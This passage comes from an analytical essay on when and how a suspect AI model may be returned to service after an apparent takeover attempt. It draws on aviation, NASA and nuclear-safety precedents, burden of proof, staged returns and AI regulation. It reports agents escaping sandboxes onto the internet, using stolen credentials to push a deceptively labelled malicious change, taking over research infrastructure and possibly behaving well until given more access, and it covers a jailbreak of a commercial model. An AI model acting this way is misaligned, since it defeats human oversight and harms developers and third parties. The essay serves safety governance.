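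That record may well have been long enough to support Boeing's estimate. If each of those cells had run for four years, the rule of three would have supported the estimate for an aircraft with 16 cells. But GS Yuasa had not analyzed whether the industrial cells worked under conditions similar to those on the aircraft. A long clean record is weak evidence about a different system, or about the same system doing different work.

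The NTSB concluded that one cell short-circuited internally and overheated, and that the heat spread to the other seven. It never established why the cell short-circuited, partly because the heat had destroyed the evidence. In 2006, GS Yuasa had driven a steel nail into one cell of a prototype battery. The cell released smoke, but the neighboring cells did not vent, and Boeing took this as evidence that a short circuit would not spread. The prototype differed from the final design, and GS Yuasa did not test it under the most severe conditions possible in service.

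Boeing changed the cells and the charging system to make a short circuit less likely, and added insulation to stop heat from spreading between cells. It also put each battery in a sealed steel enclosure, with a duct to carry heat and gas out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the redesign on April 19 and ordered its installation three days later, 19 months before the NTSB finished its report. Some of the changes to the cells were based on guesses about the cause, but the enclosure would help whatever the cause was.

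The NTSB later recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to deliberately overheat a cell in an installed battery and show that nothing hazardous gets out. The NTSB found Boeing's description of the tests it had run consistent with these recommendations. Boeing could test the enclosure this way without knowing what had started the fires.

### Fixing the cause and limiting the harm

In terms of the decision rule, the Comet's engineers tried to lower p, the probability that the fault remained, while Boeing's enclosure lowered L, the expected loss if it did. The Comet's return was safe only if the true cause was on the engineers' list. If they were 80 percent sure that it was, and every modification worked perfectly, there was still a 20 percent chance that the aircraft was as dangerous as before. More work on the listed causes would not have reduced that chance.

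Boeing needed to know what a battery failure could release, even without knowing its cause. A failure could produce heat, pressure, smoke and flammable liquid, in amounts limited by the size of the battery. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the Boston incident to Boeing's failure to design for the most severe effects of a short circuit, so the main criticism was that Boeing had not limited the harm a failure could do.

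Engineers could restrict how they used the Comet, even though no enclosure could have saved one whose cabin burst at 27,000 feet. In June 1954, the RAE began flying a Comet with its cabin unpressurized, which removed the most dangerous load. These flights were useful for research, but an airline needed to carry passengers at high altitude and couldn't operate under that restriction. A suspect AI model may have the same problem if its safe uses exclude most of what made it valuable.

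### Why an AI model is harder to contain

A containment test establishes less for an AI model than for a battery, because a model can look for gaps in its enclosure. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within a day of the July 7 restart. Boeing could start a severe battery fire and check whether the enclosure held, but a developer can't be sure it has seen the worst that a model might try. The developer therefore needs a red team at least as capable as the model, and it has to repeat the test whenever new tools make the model more capable.

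Batteries also tend to fail separately. If 1 percent of enclosures are defective, about 10 of every 1,000 battery fires will get out, probably on different aircraft at different times. Copies of a model share weights and often the same kind of sandbox, so a 1 percent chance that the sandbox has a usable gap is closer to a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 copies can get out. The average number of escapes is the same, but 1,000 escapes at once could be far more than 100 times as bad as 10.

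Even on a completely isolated computer, a useful model has some influence over the outside world, because people read its answers and may follow its advice or run its code on other machines. Limiting the model to tasks whose results people can easily check reduces this influence but makes the model less useful.

As in OpenAI's restricted returns, a developer can still assume that the model has the disposition and work out how much harm it could do. The developer should consider both what the model could do inside the sandbox and what it could reach if it got out. A sandbox is much safer on a machine that holds no credentials and has no connection to other models' training than on one in the middle of a research cluster.

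### What a staged return needs

The Comets went straight back to full passenger service, so the first sign that the modifications had failed was another crash. In a staged return, the developer starts with restricted service and widens it step by step. The developer should set the terms of the return before switching the model on, before a run of good results gives anyone a reason to favor lenient terms.

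The first level of restored service must be one where a failure by the model would be survivable even if containment failed too. After a suspected takeover attempt, this probably means research on an isolated machine, or a few staff using the model for work that gives it no access to important systems.

The developer should also decide in advance how long the first stage will last and how many tasks the model must complete in it. A period of weeks isn't enough by itself, because the model might do very little work in that time. Without a fixed target, managers could end the stage early after a good start, or decide that an unfavorable result didn't count.

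A clean record should not be enough to move the model up a level. The developer might also require results from a second team's tests, or a red-team exercise on the safeguards for the next level. The developer should add users and tools in separate steps, since otherwise nobody can tell which change caused a new problem. The steps should also be small. If a clean first stage is the only evidence, a second stage with ten times as many tasks has only a 1 in 11 chance of being clean too.

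Finally, the developer should list the events that will take the model out of service again:

- The model tries to repeat the incident, even if a safeguard stops it.
- The model gets past any part of its enclosure, even if it does no harm.
- Somebody discovers that an assumption in the safety case is false.
- A sibling model shows the same behavior.
- Investigators find a cause that the restrictions don't address.

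After the Boston fire, the FAA announced a review of the 787 and let the aircraft keep flying until a second battery failed. That may have been justified after one fire on a parked aircraft, but it would be reckless to keep an AI model in service until it made a second takeover attempt.

Sensitive triggers also produce false alarms. If reviewers mistake an innocent action for an attempt once in 100,000 tasks, a model doing 500 tasks a day will cause a false alarm about every 200 days, and one doing a million tasks a day will cause ten a day. Automatic withdrawal is therefore practical at the first level, but later levels may need a quick check while the model is paused. The developer should also have another way to get the work done, or it will be tempted to dismiss every alarm.

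### How little a few quiet weeks prove

Boeing could not have shown that its redesign worked by flying the 787 for a few weeks. The fleet had suffered two battery failures in about 52,000 flight hours, or one per 26,000 hours. Fifty jets each flying 10 hours a day would fly 10,500 hours in three weeks. Even if the redesign had achieved nothing, there was a 67 percent chance of no failures in that time, so a clean result would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favor of the redesign. By the rule of three, ruling out the old failure rate with 95 percent confidence would have taken about 78,000 hours without a failure, or five months at the same rate of flying.

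A suspect AI model in restricted service has the same problem, and it gets worse if the developer plans to release the model widely. The table assumes that staff give the model 500 tasks a day and that users would give it a million a day after a general release.

| Length of clean service | Tasks completed | Highest rate of misbehavior not ruled out | Incidents per day at that rate after general release |
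|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 10,500 | 1 in 3,500 | 286 |
| 3 months | 45,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 67 |
| 1 year | 182,500 | 1 in 61,000 | 16 |
| 10 years | 1,825,000 | 1 in 608,000 | 1.6 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume every task is equally likely to trigger the fault. If only 2 percent of tasks are as long and difficult as the one in the incident, three weeks of service include just 210 of them. A clean record then rules out only failure rates above 1 in 70 on such tasks. If the model is waiting for more access before it misbehaves, a clean record is no evidence that it is safe, because it would behave well for as long as the restrictions lasted.

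The risk can also grow with use. Comets carried passengers for 20 months before the Elba crash, and every flight added to the metal fatigue. Agents that keep notes or exchange messages may behave differently after months of work than in the first week.

Restricted service can still reveal a fault that appears often, and it shows whether staff can shut the model down promptly in practice. It also gives investigators more time to find the cause before the model returns to full service.

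### When to train a replacement

The Comet did not return to commercial service for another four years, and by then it was a new version, the Comet 4. AI developers can usually replace a model much sooner, so they should consider doing so before they spend months trying to justify returning a suspect one to service.

A replacement's main advantage is a lower prior. In the worked example, a prior of 20 percent and a combined likelihood ratio of 15 were enough for uses where L is less than 60 times B. A newly trained model with a prior of 1 percent that did equally well in the same investigations would qualify for uses where L is up to about 1,500 times B.

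This advantage disappears if the new model inherits the fault, as OpenAI's replacement for the September model might. A newly built Comet of the original design would have had the same window corners. A replacement with the same base and tasks might still have a prior close to 20 percent.

The developer could instead change everything it suspects, including the base model, the tasks and the graders. That would probably help, but like the Comet modifications of early 1954, it works only if the true cause is among the things changed. The new training could also introduce new faults. The Comet 4's designers were in a better position because investigators had found the fatigue by then.

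Replacing the suspect model makes the most sense when the fault probably arose at a stage that the developer can leave out of the replacement's training, or when the incident model may have tampered with the suspect's weights. It also makes sense when the intended use requires access too broad to contain. If the developer needs the model only for low-stakes work on an isolated network, returning the suspect may be good enough. Even after replacing it, the developer should keep the old weights in secure storage as a possible positive control.

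A new model also lets the developer build in protection from the start. As the FAA explains, de Havilland designed the Comet's critical parts to last for a calculated number of flights. Boeing designed its 707 with backup structure and ways to stop a crack from spreading, so that the aircraft could survive the failure of a part. The developer of a replacement model could likewise plan the model's tools and permissions assuming that it has the same fault as the old one.

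## Who should bear the burden of proof

A developer may want to return the suspect model to service rather than replace it, even though the evidence doesn't settle whether that is safe. The outcome then depends on who had to prove what. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the decision-maker, and the two can fall on different parties. For example, a regulator might require a developer to hand over its test results but still have to convince a court that the model is dangerous. There also has to be a default that determines whether the model stays off or returns to service if nobody persuades the decision-maker.

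Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be. In the worked example, the sibling still had a 1.6 percent chance of having the disposition after the investigations. A developer who had to prove safety would need to get that below 0.01 percent for a general release with tools. If objectors instead had to prove that the model probably had the disposition, they would need to show a chance above 50 percent. Neither side can meet its standard, so the sibling stays out of service if the developer has the burden and returns if the objectors do.

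The decision rule doesn't depend on who presents the evidence. If there is a 1.6 percent probability that the sibling is unsound, a general release has an expected loss of 160 times B, where B is the benefit of returning a sound model, so the sibling should stay off. But the rule needs an honest estimate of that probability, and the burden of proof affects which tests people run and which results they disclose.

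### The case for making the developer prove safety

Buhl and colleagues take this position, since their safety cases start from the assumption that the system is unsafe. OpenAI takes a similar view of frontier training runs in its September guidelines.

The main argument for placing the burden on the developer is that it has the weights, logs and training record, understands them, and benefits if the model returns to service. If the model stays off by default, the developer gains nothing by withholding evidence. Returning it by default would give the developer a reason to avoid tests that might go badly.

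Reviewers still have to decide how to treat information the developer leaves out. Redwood Research faced this problem when reviewing OpenAI's claim that accidentally grading models' reasoning had done little damage. The reviewer described three approaches: assume the missing information supports the developer, ignore claims the developer hasn't backed up, or assume the developer reported only what helped its case. OpenAI's post looked very reasonable under the first approach, somewhat worse under the second, and "absolutely not convincing" under the third. The reviewer still mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion.

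The third approach is the right one for a high-stakes return, because a developer can usually fix the problem by disclosing more. In this case, OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before it published. A developer can share commercially sensitive facts, such as the scale of a training run, in confidence with whoever makes the decision.

### The case for making objectors prove danger

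Withdrawing a widely used model is expensive, and no test can prove that a model lacks a hidden disposition. An objector can always name another untested condition. If the developer has to answer every such doubt, a sound model might never return, and a competitor could do a lot of damage with a weak allegation.

Anthropic made part of this case in June 2026, after the US government restricted two of its models because of a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in one of them. Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. According to IT Brief UK, it argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But Anthropic doesn't hold the full position. It supports a legal process for blocking unsafe models, provided it is transparent,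 fair, clear and based on technical facts.

The weakness of this position is that objectors seldom have the evidence they would need. A developer could withhold the incident model and the training record, and win because nobody outside could show that the sibling models shared the fault. The developer would also benefit from never having checked them for it.

A narrower version is more convincing. There should be some reason to suspect a model before its developer has to defend it, such as a base or training tasks shared with the model involved in the incident, or a similar action in its own logs. Requiring a reason to withdraw a model is compatible with requiring the developer to justify returning it to service.

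### Letting the burden depend on the model and its use

The burden could also depend on how closely the model was connected to the incident and what level of service the developer wants. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar, asking for an especially high bar where a model is demonstrably capable of catastrophic failure. OpenAI's reviews vary with the level of service, becoming more demanding as a model moves from research to outside users.

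The decision rule can be used to assign the burden of proof to whoever would lose if nobody produced more evidence. The table assigns the burden for three models, using the same illustrative stakes as before. The ratio shows how strongly the new evidence must favor the side of the party with the burden.

| Model | Starting probability of the disposition | Isolated research (L is 10 times B) | General release with tools (L is 10,000 times B) |
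|---|---|---|---|
| Incident model | 90% | Developer, 90 | Developer, 90,000 |
| Close sibling | 20% | Developer, 2.5 | Developer, 2,500 |
| Distant relative | 1% | Objector, about 10 | Developer, 101 |

Anyone who wants to stop isolated research on a distant relative of the suspect model has to present evidence of a fault. For a general release with tools, the developer bears the burden of proof for all three models, but how much it has to prove depends on the model.

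This arrangement is the most sensible of the three, but it gives developers a reason to argue that their models are only distantly related to the incident. Developers should therefore have to produce provenance records in every case. Until they do, the decision-maker should treat the model as a close sibling.

### What a developer can be expected to prove

A developer can make the case for a restricted return even if nobody can prove the model innocent. The claim that a model has no tendency to seize control covers every situation the model could ever meet. The developer can make a much smaller claim, for example that 50 staff can use the model on an isolated network for three months with less than a stated chance of serious harm. Engineers can test this claim by attacking the network, timing the shutdown, and measuring how often the monitor catches misconduct.

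Objectors must also be specific when the claim they dispute is limited in scope. If the claim is about a network, someone who objects that the model "might be hiding something" must explain how whatever is hidden could get out of the network or do harm inside it.

The reply gets weaker as the proposed use gets broader. A general release with tools covers almost anything users might ask for, so the claim is hardly bounded and the developer nearly has to clear the model after all. Some sound models would then stay out of service for good. The presumption of innocence exists to protect people from punishment, so it doesn't apply to keeping a product off the market, though this may seem unfair to a developer whose model did nothing wrong. The decision rule already includes the loss from keeping the product off the market, as B.

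### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's two shuttle disasters show what can happen when the people who suspect a danger have to prove it. On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from closing properly, and recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged the advice. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and recommended a launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

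Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified to the Rogers Commission, which reported on the Challenger disaster in June 1986, that he and his colleagues had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe" to launch. In a normal flight review, contractors instead had to show that they were ready to fly.

The engineers' evidence looked inconclusive on the evening before the Challenger launch, partly because a flight at 75°F had also damaged its seals. But the discussion had focused on the flights with damage. When the commission included the flights without damage, it found that seals had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been about 1 in 300. The data already existed, but the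 engineers had only hours to make their case. If the default had been to wait, an inconclusive chart would have delayed the launch and given the engineers time to improve the chart.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers assessing the damage wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but shuttle managers did not pursue them because the engineers had not established a mandatory need. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, published that August, said the engineers had been put in the position of having to prove that the situation was unsafe, "a reversal of the usual requirement to prove that a situation is safe".

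Columbia's engineers had to show that there was a danger before they could get the pictures they needed as evidence. Outsiders who suspect that an AI model is unsafe may be in the same position if they need access to the model to justify their request for access.

The burden can also shift inside an AI company during an alert. When OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that the ExploitGym run could continue, the default was to carry on. OpenAI's August rules reversed that default for the most serious alerts, so staff must now show that an alarm is false to avoid a pause.

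### Davis-Besse

The history of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio includes both kinds of burden. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), worried about cracks in the reactor, drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The plant's operator, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the pressurized water.

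The NRC's inspector general reported that December that, in deciding to wait, the agency appeared to have informally adopted "an unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut a plant. The NRC's actual standard was reasonable assurance of safety, and the missing inspection was a reason to doubt that the plant met it.

The burden of proof was much clearer for the restart. The NRC already had a procedure, Manual Chapter 0350, for plants shut down because of serious performance problems. The reactor would stay off by default. An NRC panel drew up a checklist, FirstEnergy had to satisfy each item, and NRC inspectors checked its work. The checklist covered the root causes of the damage, the condition of safety equipment, the plant's safety programs, and the management failures that had let the corrosion continue for years.

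During the shutdown, engineers looked beyond the damaged lid and found that debris could disable pumps needed to cool the reactor in an emergency. The NRC approved the restart in March 2004, about two years after the discovery of the lid damage, and ordered annual outside assessments of the plant for five years.

A similar procedure for AI models could name the decision-maker and set the default before an incident, then require a checklist before the developer reported its results. That would leave less room for anyone to change the standard because they liked or disliked a particular model. The technical problem would remain, because inspectors can examine a new reactor lid but could not verify a checklist item such as "no hidden disposition". The items would have to be bounded claims about the model's use. Requiring the root cause without exception might also keep a model out of service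 forever, so the procedure should specify when strong limits on harm can compensate for an unknown cause.

### Who judges

A burden of proof means little if the developer also decides whether it has met it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. Their published terms show that this work was far from an independent judgment on whether to return a model to service.

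OpenAI set the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts that METR reviewed came from July 7 or later. This excluded most of the training in which agents had first used message boards, as well as the takeover of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on July 19. The agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, how they collaborated, whether they concealed anything, and whether the test had contributed. They left out the questions that matter most for a return: how the behavior arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and, according to Redwood Research, the effectiveness of safeguards and OpenAI's planned remedies.

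OpenAI had locked IM1 away, so the investigators could not run it. They could read what the model had done but not test why. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier review with better access, in which OpenAI and three other developers let METR use their most capable internal models.

OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One acknowledged redaction concerned how IM1 was trained and used, which outsiders would need to know to identify its siblings. OpenAI limited the report to 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

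GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, although it had taken part in the break-in. In one case, it described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under an innocent-looking label, but its summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to check, suggested that Sol may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst had misled them on purpose, but neither would make a good judge.

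METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits for the work. A harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and METR acknowledged that this concern had affected its judgment calls about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its substantive claims.

OpenAI responded to requests. It had planned for two days of on-site work but invited the investigators back twice. For the first two visits, the investigators relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and by the end they had about 1,300. METR said each return visit substantially deepened its understanding, so the original terms would have produced a much poorer report.

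Public disclosure was also limited. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt given to the agents. Outsiders would need that prompt to reconstruct the incident because the wording of a restriction can matter a great deal, as AISI's tests of Astra showed.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that independent researchers conduct the most serious investigations, or at least review them. Repairs can also go unconfirmed. In October, The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they found in a separate review.

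In aviation, the NTSB investigates accidents and the FAA decides whether an aircraft may fly. The NTSB uses technical help from manufacturers but writes its own conclusions. Whoever decides whether a suspect AI model returns to service should at least be able to demand records, choose their own tests and refuse to let the model return. METR and Redwood Research had none of these powers in July and August, and they didn't claim to be deciding whether any model should return.

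### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government decided whether a commercial model could return to service. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

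On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The concern about Fable was that people could misuse it. Nobody alleged that it had done anything on its own, so it was not a suspect model in the sense used for IM1 and Sol.

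The order put nearly the whole burden on Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, though it cited laws on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. Both accounts could be right if the letter described a danger without giving facts about the models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the letter contained no specific details of the concern. Anthropic said at the time that it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak and had to work from a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

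Anthropic's best evidence was its finding that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. If so, the jailbreak could add little harm, and suspending Fable did little to keep that capability from attackers. This doesn't fully answer the government's concern, since one successful jailbreak might suggest that worse ones exist. Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior.

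Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it blocked more harmless coding requests too. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers found both the old and the new ones "extraordinarily strong", so it is hard to tell how much the new classifier affected the decision.

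Mythos returned first, although it had weaker safeguards. On June 26 the government approved access to it for a set of US organizations. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable was available worldwide the next day. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. DW reports that he also cited promises from Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes giving the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

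The Commerce Department imposed the restrictions, tested the safeguards and approved the return. Unlike those who judged OpenAI's restarts, it was independent of the developer, but neither Lutnick's statement nor Anthropic's account gives the standard the evidence had to meet. The 18-day suspension might have been justified as an emergency measure while the government examined the report. Such a power would be fairer if the government had to show the developer its evidence within a few days and state what would end the suspension.

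### What the law requires

The European Union has the clearest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Those commitments could serve as conditions for returning a model to service, but the Act doesn't specify what evidence the provider would need.

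Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies a gap in this duty, which applies only once a model is on the market. IM1 was never on the market. The article also reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Companies would then have to produce evidence, but someone would still have to decide what it proved.

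California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers some of what the EU's reporting duty does not. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure and fines. Neither sets conditions for returning a withdrawn model to service, so a developer could report an incident on time, switch the model back on the same day, and still comply with both states' reporting rules.
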